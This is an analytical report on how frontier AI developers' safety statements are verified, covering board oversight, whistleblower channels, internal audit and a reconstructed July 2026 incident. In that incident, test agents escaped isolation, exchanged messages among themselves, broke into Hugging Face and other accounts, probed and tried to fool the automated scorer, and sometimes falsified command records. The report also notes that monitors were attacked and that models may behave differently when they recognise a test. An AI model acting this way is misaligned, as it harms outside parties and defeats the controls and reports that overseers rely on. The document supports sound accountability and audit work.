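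Both companies' documents give the least detail about the internal team. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges before a release whether safeguards are sufficient, which is different from testing months later whether they still work as the company described. A legal review can confirm that a required document exists without examining the evidence in it. An internal audit department could test the safeguards and examine the evidence, but neither company's framework describes one.

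The accord's strictest requirements concern the information that directors receive. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that the board committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors. If companies follow this literally, directors will no longer hear only the chief executive's summary. They could then catch a false statement about a safety test by comparing it with reports from the people who ran the test and from those who checked it.

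The National Law Review observes that the accord does not set auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. If a chief executive announces that the company passed its audit, the public may therefore have to rely on the company's word, and that claim would itself need checking.

It is hard to credit the accord with much so far. OpenAI announced on 28 September, the day before the signing, that it would hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safeguards and a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Much of this responded to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety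 Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open how many of these decisions either body will see.

Around the beginning of December, OpenAI proposed to other companies shared industry standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in October, but The Standard does not report when the company set it up, so the committee may be older than the accord. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to thezvi's account of the filing.

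### How employees can object

Employees who work on a model are often the first to know that a statement about it is wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has given some of them a protected way to report this since January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

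Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report or its response with that person. Without this exception, the law would require the company to give a complaint about a chief executive's statements to the chief executive, who has the most power over the person who complained.

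Anthropic's own channel covers more people and more subjects. Any staff member can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, though he and the officer approve Risk Reports together.

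Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a violation of the Preparedness Framework, or about how the company applies it, under a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI commits to investigate and to take corrective action if the evidence supports the report.

All of these channels work only if someone who knows the facts also hears what the leader said. A misleading claim in an interview or a system card can reach every employee, including evaluators who may recognise the error, but a claim in a board meeting reaches only the people in the room. When Altman told OpenAI's directors that three products had passed a safety review, the staff who knew that only one had passed may never have heard what he said. Companies could reduce this risk by showing the safety sections of board papers to the evaluators whose work they summarise and asking them to confirm or correct the summary.

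### What the directors can find out

OpenAI's directors depend heavily on the people whose statements they are supposed to check. In 2024, the company wrote that its leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and meet representatives of the safety and security teams. These meetings give directors a chance to hear a different account if they can choose whom to meet and can talk without executives present, but OpenAI did not promise either condition.

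Anthropic's directors and trustees receive the whole Risk Report and the internal comments, not just a briefing, but the report is still the company's own account of its tests. Few directors could make much use of the raw outputs, since a single evaluation can produce thousands of pages. They need someone who answers only to them and can compare a sample of the outputs with the report.

Neither company has described such a staff. When OpenAI founded its committee in May 2024, it promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce, but the company itself would retain them. Kolter and Christiano know enough about machine learning to notice a weak test, so the committee depends less on management's explanations. They still don't have time to repeat the work. Narasimhan and Liddell, whose careers have been outside AI research, would need expert help even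 to decide what to ask.

It is also unclear whether either board has ever overruled management on a safety question. The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI delayed, would have been a natural occasion to do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

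The decision is evidence that OpenAI's staff can successfully object to a commercially valuable release, but not that the committee could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have influenced releases without formally vetoing them, for example by asking a question that led executives to postpone their plans. OpenAI could let outsiders judge the committee's influence without revealing technical secrets by stating after each major release whether the committee had asked for more tests, a delay or other changes, and how management responded.

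## What would an internal audit department add?

An internal audit department is independent of management and reports to the board, so it could give directors safety information that does not pass through the chief executive. This is central to Schuett's argument that frontier developers need one.

### Schuett's case

Schuett worries that staff may adopt a "box-ticking mindset" and follow a safety framework only on paper. Auditors could question one-sided readings of test results, interview the people who ran the tests and attend the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also hire outside hackers to test whether the company's security is as good as its security team believes.

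An internal audit department would give directors a way to check what executives tell them. Schuett, writing before the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, found it difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in the events of November 2023 at OpenAI. Later testimony makes part of that question easier to answer, because an auditor could have searched the safety board's records for the three approvals that Tasha McCauley remembered Altman claiming. But the auditor would first have needed to know what Altman had told the directors, so internal auditors should read the board of directors' papers and minutes as well as the company's test records.

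Schuett also suggests that employees could take safety concerns to the auditors, though he admits this is not typically their job. At Anthropic, the officer who interprets the scaling policy also receives complaints about breaches of it. Taking those complaints to an auditor would help, because the auditor would not have an earlier interpretation of the policy to defend.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He knew of no frontier developer with an internal audit department, so his case depends on an analogy with banks and other established companies. The analogy is convincing for checking whether staff followed a procedure, but weaker for judging a new kind of risk.

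### Friction, capture and skill

Schuett names several limits. Audits take up researchers' and executives' time, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He replies that a delay may be in the company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors punished that error at once because it was visible. The harm from a dangerous model might fall on other people or come much later, so a company's self-interest is a less reliable reason to accept delay. A better reply is that many audits examine past decisions and do not hold up the next release. These audits still take time from safety staff, who could be running tests instead of answering an auditor's questions.

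Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence an internal audit department despite its formal independence, which Schuett calls capture. He proposes adding outside auditors and testers, which helps if they do not depend on the same managers for their fees and access. Much also depends on who appoints the head of audit, who sets the budget, and whether directors meet the auditors without executives in the room. Even a formally independent auditor has a personal interest in the next release if most of their savings are in the company's shares.

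The last limit is that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. This is realistic for checking approvals and records, which requires little knowledge of machine learning. It is less convincing for judging a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge, because many of the people able to find flaws in the test may already work for the company.

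Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. He doesn't measure either, but he is probably right about factual claims about procedure, since checking such a claim takes little work relative to the harm that could result if directors relied on a false one. He also doubts that companies should be free to choose whether to have an internal audit department, and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary.

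### How a department could work

Schuett left open how a developer would organise the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options. Auditors could examine the model itself, for example whether its safeguards block dangerous requests. They could examine the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Or they could examine governance, including who approved a release and what information that person had.

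Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, because auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents. Their findings also stay useful for longer. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so within a year of an audit, a company may have replaced the tested model about three times while its approval procedure has hardly changed. Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits as a baseline, with extra reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

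A company could employ all its auditors, contract the whole job to an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the company and would need access to very sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully contracted service in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

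If a company hires its auditors from within, a former safety researcher may end up auditing safeguards she helped design. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period before anyone audits their own earlier work.

Auditors also need access to the right evidence, which Gomez and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide.
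- Procedural information, such as test methods and system documentation, shows how a control should work.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do.
- Technical information, such as system logs, raw test results and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), shows how the model and its safeguards behave.

Technical information, such as the model's weights, is the most dangerous to share, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Not all auditors need this information, so the company can let a few technical specialists work in a secure environment from which they cannot export data, while their colleagues read policies and minutes on ordinary systems. If the company withholds evidence that a conclusion requires, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance", a lower level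 of confidence, and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

Internal auditors send their report to management and the board. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone can investigate an incident. The auditors rate the problem as medium, explain that the company may not find the cause and the incident could happen again, and recommend keeping data from suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. The report includes management's response, the name of the person responsible for the work and a due date, so directors can later ask that person whether it is done.

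### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a reason to assign this work to someone. Published in July 2025, it sets out one way to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts a web edition of the safety rules, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's processes for assessing and reducing severe risks are adequate. This assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external.

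A company can comply with the measure by giving the job to, for example, a chief audit executive or a relevant sub-committee, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent". Small and medium-sized companies can comply by having the board itself periodically assess the processes.

A company could use the words "or equivalent" to argue that a compliance team does the same job, even if that team reports to the chief executive. The measure bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development, but sets no similar rule for the person who provides assurance. A signatory could therefore satisfy the wording with a much less independent arrangement than Schuett recommends, although the regulator might not accept it as appropriate.

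Other provisions would help auditors. Boards must check whether people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show the records to the EU's AI Office on request. An auditor could use the same records to check release approvals.

The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act, according to the code's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may also comply by other means and that enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026. Companies willing to follow the code may still have to reorganise. *EU AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that the code's guidelines on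 audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes.

Few developers have publicly committed to internal audits of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and seven got 0% for the involvement of internal audit. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, clearly committed to independent internal audits of whether it follows its own policy. The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company that scored 0% may have internal auditors who examine only its finances, or who check safety even though the framework doesn't mention it.

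OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not describe an internal audit department. The White House Accord calls for an internal team, which could become such a department if it reported to directors and its members did not run the controls.

### One audit from start to finish

The following example is invented, but each step uses ordinary audit methods. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that "every release received the required sign-off" last year.

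The auditor begins by writing down what would make the statement true. She decides whether "release" includes access for a few selected customers, or a small update to an existing model. She also checks whose approval the company's policy required. At OpenAI, she would look for both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. Her test is whether an authorised person approved the exact version released, in writing, before the release. She sets this test in advance so that no one can loosen it once the results are known.

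Next, she needs a complete list of releases. The safety team offers a list of the ten models it reviewed, but a model that skipped review would not be on it. She instead takes the list from the system that puts models into service, checks it against billing records and public announcements in case that system missed any, and finds twelve releases.

She then inspects the file for each one. Staff may have tested one version and released another, so a signature is not enough. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the two versions' cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from a model's files that change if the files change. If the fingerprints match, the tested and released versions are the same. She also checks that the person who signed had the authority to do so and had received the test results.

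| What the auditor found | Releases | Did the release meet the test? |
|---|---:|---|
| Approval by the right person, for the right version, before release | 9 | Yes |
| Approval dated the day after release | 1 | No |
| Minor update with a written exemption made before release | 1 | No approval required |
| No approval, only an email saying that the lawyers had waived the review | 1 | No |

The auditor then follows up on the exceptions. For the late approval, the minutes show that the committee met four days before the release and agreed to it, but its chair forgot to sign. This is a record-keeping failure, though the release still fails the test. The email is more serious because it came from a product manager and the general counsel has no record of a waiver. The auditor asks the manager which lawyer gave the advice and whether the company used the same explanation for other models. Mira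 Murati asked OpenAI's general counsel a similar question about one model. The auditor asks because a file is missing, whether or not anyone distrusts the chief executive.

She also looks for the cause and finds that the release system lets staff launch a model without entering an approval number. Blaming the manager would not fix this, so someone else in a hurry could still launch a model without one.

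In her report, she tells the board's audit committee that eleven releases required approval and nine received it properly, so the chief executive's statement was false. She also explains that he relied on the safety team's list, which makes it more likely that he made an honest mistake. Managers may correct factual errors in a draft but may not remove a finding. They agree to change the release system by a certain date, and she names the person responsible for the change in the report.

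After that date, the auditor tries to launch a harmless test model without an approval number. If the system blocks her, she also checks the next few real releases, because staff may have found a way around it. If the change is late, the head of audit tells the committee.

### How many files to inspect

With twelve releases, the auditor should inspect every file. A random sample of six would have had about a 23% chance of missing both failures, and saving a few days of work isn't worth that risk when the claim concerns every release.

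Training runs, by contrast, can be too numerous to check individually. A developer may carry out thousands, many of them small experiments, and its policy might require approval for each. If checking the file for each of 5,000 runs took an hour, the job would take 5,000 hours. The sample audit plan of Gomez and colleagues allows 80 to 100 days for a single audit, or at most about 800 hours, so the auditor has to draw a random sample.

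Suppose 5% of the files lack an approval. Each file she picks has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that 20 random files are all in order is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

She would miss the problem about 36% of the time. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure, she needs to sample 59 files, the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is no more than 0.05. If only 1% of the files lacked approval, she would need 299. These figures assume a random sample from a set much larger than the sample.

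A clean sample of 59 is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but it doesn't show that there are none. If almost 250 of the 5,000 runs lacked approval, a sample of that size would still come back clean about one time in twenty. If just one run lacked approval, the sample would include it only about 1% of the time. Anyone who has checked only a sample should therefore not tell the board that "every run was approved".

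If the sample contains failures, it gives only a rough idea of how common they are. For example, three failures in 59 files would suggest a rate of about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

She can do better by choosing runs according to their risk. A few very large runs may produce the most dangerous models, so she can inspect all of those and a random sample of the rest. Software can also search all 5,000 records for missing approvals much faster than she can, but it won't flag a manager who approved forty runs in one minute without reading anything, unless someone has set it to check for that pattern.

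### What the approvals cannot show

Even if all the approvals were in order, the models might not be safe, because the tests behind them may have been too easy or too narrow. Gomez and colleagues warn that an audit of governance alone cannot establish whether technical safeguards work. They cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but did not fix known security weaknesses that attackers then exploited.

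Auditors with technical skills could examine the tests too. Schuett suggests they study how a developer chooses which abilities to test for, and ask other developers what they test for. Auditors could also try to predict later test results from earlier ones. If the predictions were badly wrong, directors would have a reason to trust the tests less. Accurate predictions would be less informative, because they might show only that the tests agree with one another. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an auditor who repeats the test will get the same reassuring result as the safety team.

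## How are a company's accounts of its own incidents checked?

Anyone checking a company's account of an incident has to rely mostly on records the company holds. Before outsiders can read an account, someone at the company has to notice the incident, keep the evidence, work out what happened, tell those affected and approve what is published. An error at one step usually carries over into the next.

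The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is an unusually detailed example of these steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task with software tools, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a short statement on 21 July and the much longer *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a joint report the same day.

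### Noticing the incident

A company's account can omit an early warning because nobody recognised it as one. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to the cyber test and saw that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.

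The shared service crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and, on 6 July, told JFrog, which makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

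The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, and it went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another alert on 19 July.

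In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the statement didn't mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up OpenAI's fuller August account by saying that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. This admission is credible because it hurts the company, but it doesn't show that the list of missed signals is complete, and the outside reviewers had no mandate to examine whether it was.

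Even on 19 July, responders didn't begin to stop the tests until more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

### Keeping the evidence

Staff who wipe a compromised machine to contain an incident may erase the only record of what an intruder did there. OpenAI reports that it preserved the shared service's storage on 5 July, and later the files that agents had left on an outside platform. It also reinstalled compromised machines, but doesn't say in the technical report whether staff copied them first.

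The intruding agents could also have edited the evidence in this case. They had administrator access to the message service by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message archive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers it unlikely that they changed the archive in any important way, but can't rule it out. Many of the agents' transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) also have small gaps, partly because their software environments sometimes reset themselves.

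### Telling those affected and approving the account

Notifying a victim helps check the company's account, because the victim has its own records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the incident. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored files. The two companies' matching records are much stronger evidence of what happened than OpenAI's logs alone.

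OpenAI was slower to tell the public who else the agents had affected. Its first statement identified only Hugging Face as a victim. On 27 July Hugging Face wrote that the agents had also entered a test environment on another provider's infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), the provider, Modal, said one of its customers had left the environment open to anyone. OpenAI updated its statement the next day to say that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more in other evaluations. The sequence suggests that Hugging Face's disclosure prompted the update, although OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's write-up and may already have been planning to update its statement.

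Executives and lawyers can shape the account by choosing what to include. OpenAI says its response teams reported regularly to executives. In one version of its statement, OpenAI also promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", the board committee that can halt a release. The technical report doesn't name who approved its text or say whether the committee asked for changes.

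OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings". CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. Readers can't tell from the report which findings CrowdStrike validated, or whether it disagreed with any.

### Correcting the account

OpenAI corrected its first statement by adding dated updates above the original text. The original had called one of the models "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be able to use it. On 28 July OpenAI said that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

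The August report disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, had helped compromise OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The July sentence was still accurate because it concerned only Hugging Face, but it offered less reassurance about the next product than readers might have thought.

Hugging Face also revised its account. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes an edit that replaced a firm claim about answer keys with a more cautious one about apparent connections. He argues that such edits don't show that public reporting failed, as long as the organisation dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when.

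The table separates the events that OpenAI's report covers. Each delay runs from the start of the event.

| Event | OpenAI discovered it | Others told | OpenAI's public account | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet during training, 26 May | Around the same time | No date given | By 26 August (at most 92 days) | Outside the reviewers' scope |
| Agents take control of an internal service, 26 June | 5 July (9 days) | JFrog, 6 July (10 days) | By 26 August (at most 61 days) | In scope, but the reviewers saw almost no transcripts from before 7 July |
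| Agents use other parties' accounts, from 9 July | By 20 July (11 days) | No date given | 28 July (19 days) | Reviewers looked at this only briefly |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face, 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days); Hugging Face published on 16 July (5 days) | METR and Redwood, 26 August (46 days) |
| Agents compromise OpenAI's own cloud systems, 19 July | Same day | Not applicable | By 26 August (at most 38 days) | Outside the reviewers' scope |

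OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face within a day of linking it to its own agents, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The events with no outside victim to announce them took longer to become public. OpenAI described some of them at the Black Hat security conference in August, before the technical report appeared.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, to analyse the data.

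OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test's design had contributed to the incident. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers couldn't search its systems themselves, so they asked for datasets and interviewed nine researchers. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away afterwards.

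This arrangement nearly produced a misleading sample. By the end of the first visit, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the author's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample of messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

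OpenAI then supplied a much broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's messages. If the reviewers had stopped after two days, they would have had to describe a very large event from a minority of its records. An internal auditor who takes the list of releases from the deployment system, rather than from the safety team, guards against the same danger.

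The review supports the main points of OpenAI's account. The unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, powered about 5%. Agents that had received impossible tasks were especially likely to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

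METR and Redwood added that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very rarely held back because of it. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, based partly on a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee had seen what the agents did to Hugging Face's systems, but the transcripts at OpenAI also recorded the agents' reasoning.

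The two August reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The reviewers used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and about 60 as motivated mainly by the scorer. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications carefully, and most agents clearly had both aims. I would not call either description false on this evidence, but OpenAI's is incomplete.

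A second discrepancy matters more for anyone who relies on the records. OpenAI writes that it observed agents trying to falsify their records, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood found false results for some commands in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These were small, obvious experiments, and the reviewers found no case of an agent successfully rewriting its earlier history. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI was describing training runs or a different set of logs. The reviewers couldn't resolve this because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims.

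The reviewers' own analysis also has a weakness, because it relied heavily on one of the models involved in the incident. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers delegated most of the work to agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. The reviewers admit that they might not have noticed if the agents had deceived them. It would have been better to use a different company's model for at least part of the analysis, if OpenAI's security rules had allowed it.

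OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the reviewers had used more than a hundred in a private version. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgements about drafting and redaction. The wish to be invited back is probably a bigger threat to their independence than the free credits.

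### METR's proposed method

METR published its proposal for a proper investigation on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would also find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

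Under the proposal, investigators would also look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour, ask whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that the full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The review at OpenAI was the narrower kind. It did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have caused more serious harm, or how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI says in its technical report that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the main model, but this finding is based only on its own analysis.

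A letter of 30 July, hosted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for a thorough investigation, supported by independent auditors, to inform further action by the US government. Investigators could ask for documents that a company would prefer not to share. METR and Redwood could only ask OpenAI, which could have refused at any point. To its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more each time.

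Outsiders later examined one of the remedies, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. On 22 October METR, which also reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's claim may still be true, because a monitor with weaknesses could have caught the July agents, which were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. But the claim is now less useful for predicting whether the monitor would catch agents that try to evade it.

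### Reporting to the authorities

Developers don't have to publish accounts of their incidents unless a law requires it, but they increasingly have to report serious ones to a public body. The European rules in the table come from the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police |
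| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

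The EU code also calls for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A regulator can compare these versions of the company's account and more easily spot an unexplained change.

All three deadlines depend on what the company knows. If we count from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, but it had made the link 23 days after the alert of 27 June. A company that fails to recognise an incident postpones its deadline, so a regulator should ask for the early alerts as well as the date of "discovery".

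California's law may not have covered this incident. Most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and some falsified records. But they aimed most of their deception at a scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether the episode showed that higher risk. The company first decides whether an incident qualifies, and the state may never learn of one it doesn't report.

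None of these rules requires anyone to verify the reports independently. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the law doesn't require it to compare them with the company's logs or hire an auditor. The public can't easily check the reports either, because the law exempts them from public records requests. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer but doesn't have to do so for every report.

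California allows members of the public to report incidents. A victim such as Hugging Face could send the state its own account, which officials could compare with the developer's. This may be the most practical check in the statute, but it works only when an incident has a victim who notices it. A developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and separate rules prohibit certain false statements.

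### When hiding an incident is a crime

An executive who conceals an incident can be personally liable. The leading American example is *United States v. Sullivan*. Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company's data security after a breach in 2014. In November 2016, about ten days after testifying to the FTC under oath, he learned that hackers had broken in again and taken records of about 57 million users and drivers.

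Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely said they had not taken or stored any data. Uber continued to deal with the FTC without telling it about the new breach. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan misled him by cutting from a draft summary the fact that the hackers had obtained personal data. Uber's new management uncovered the truth and disclosed the breach that November.

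A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

An executive at an AI company would risk similar charges by hiding a breach from an agency that was already investigating the company's security. The obstruction statute also covers inquiries by Congress, so giving a false account to a Senate committee examining an incident could lead to charges. People below the chief executive can be charged too. Sullivan was convicted for his own part in the concealment, and part of the evidence concerned what he told his boss.

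The comparison with Sullivan doesn't apply to a company that publishes late, overlooks an alert or describes an incident too favourably, because prosecutors had to prove that he acted corruptly and took active steps to hide what he knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, which is close to the opposite of what Sullivan did.

Misprision would be especially hard to apply to a break-in by AI agents, because the charge requires that somebody committed an underlying felony. The people who hacked Uber knew what they were doing. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If no person intended the break-in, there might be no felony to conceal. A leader who hid such an incident from an open investigation could still face the obstruction charge.

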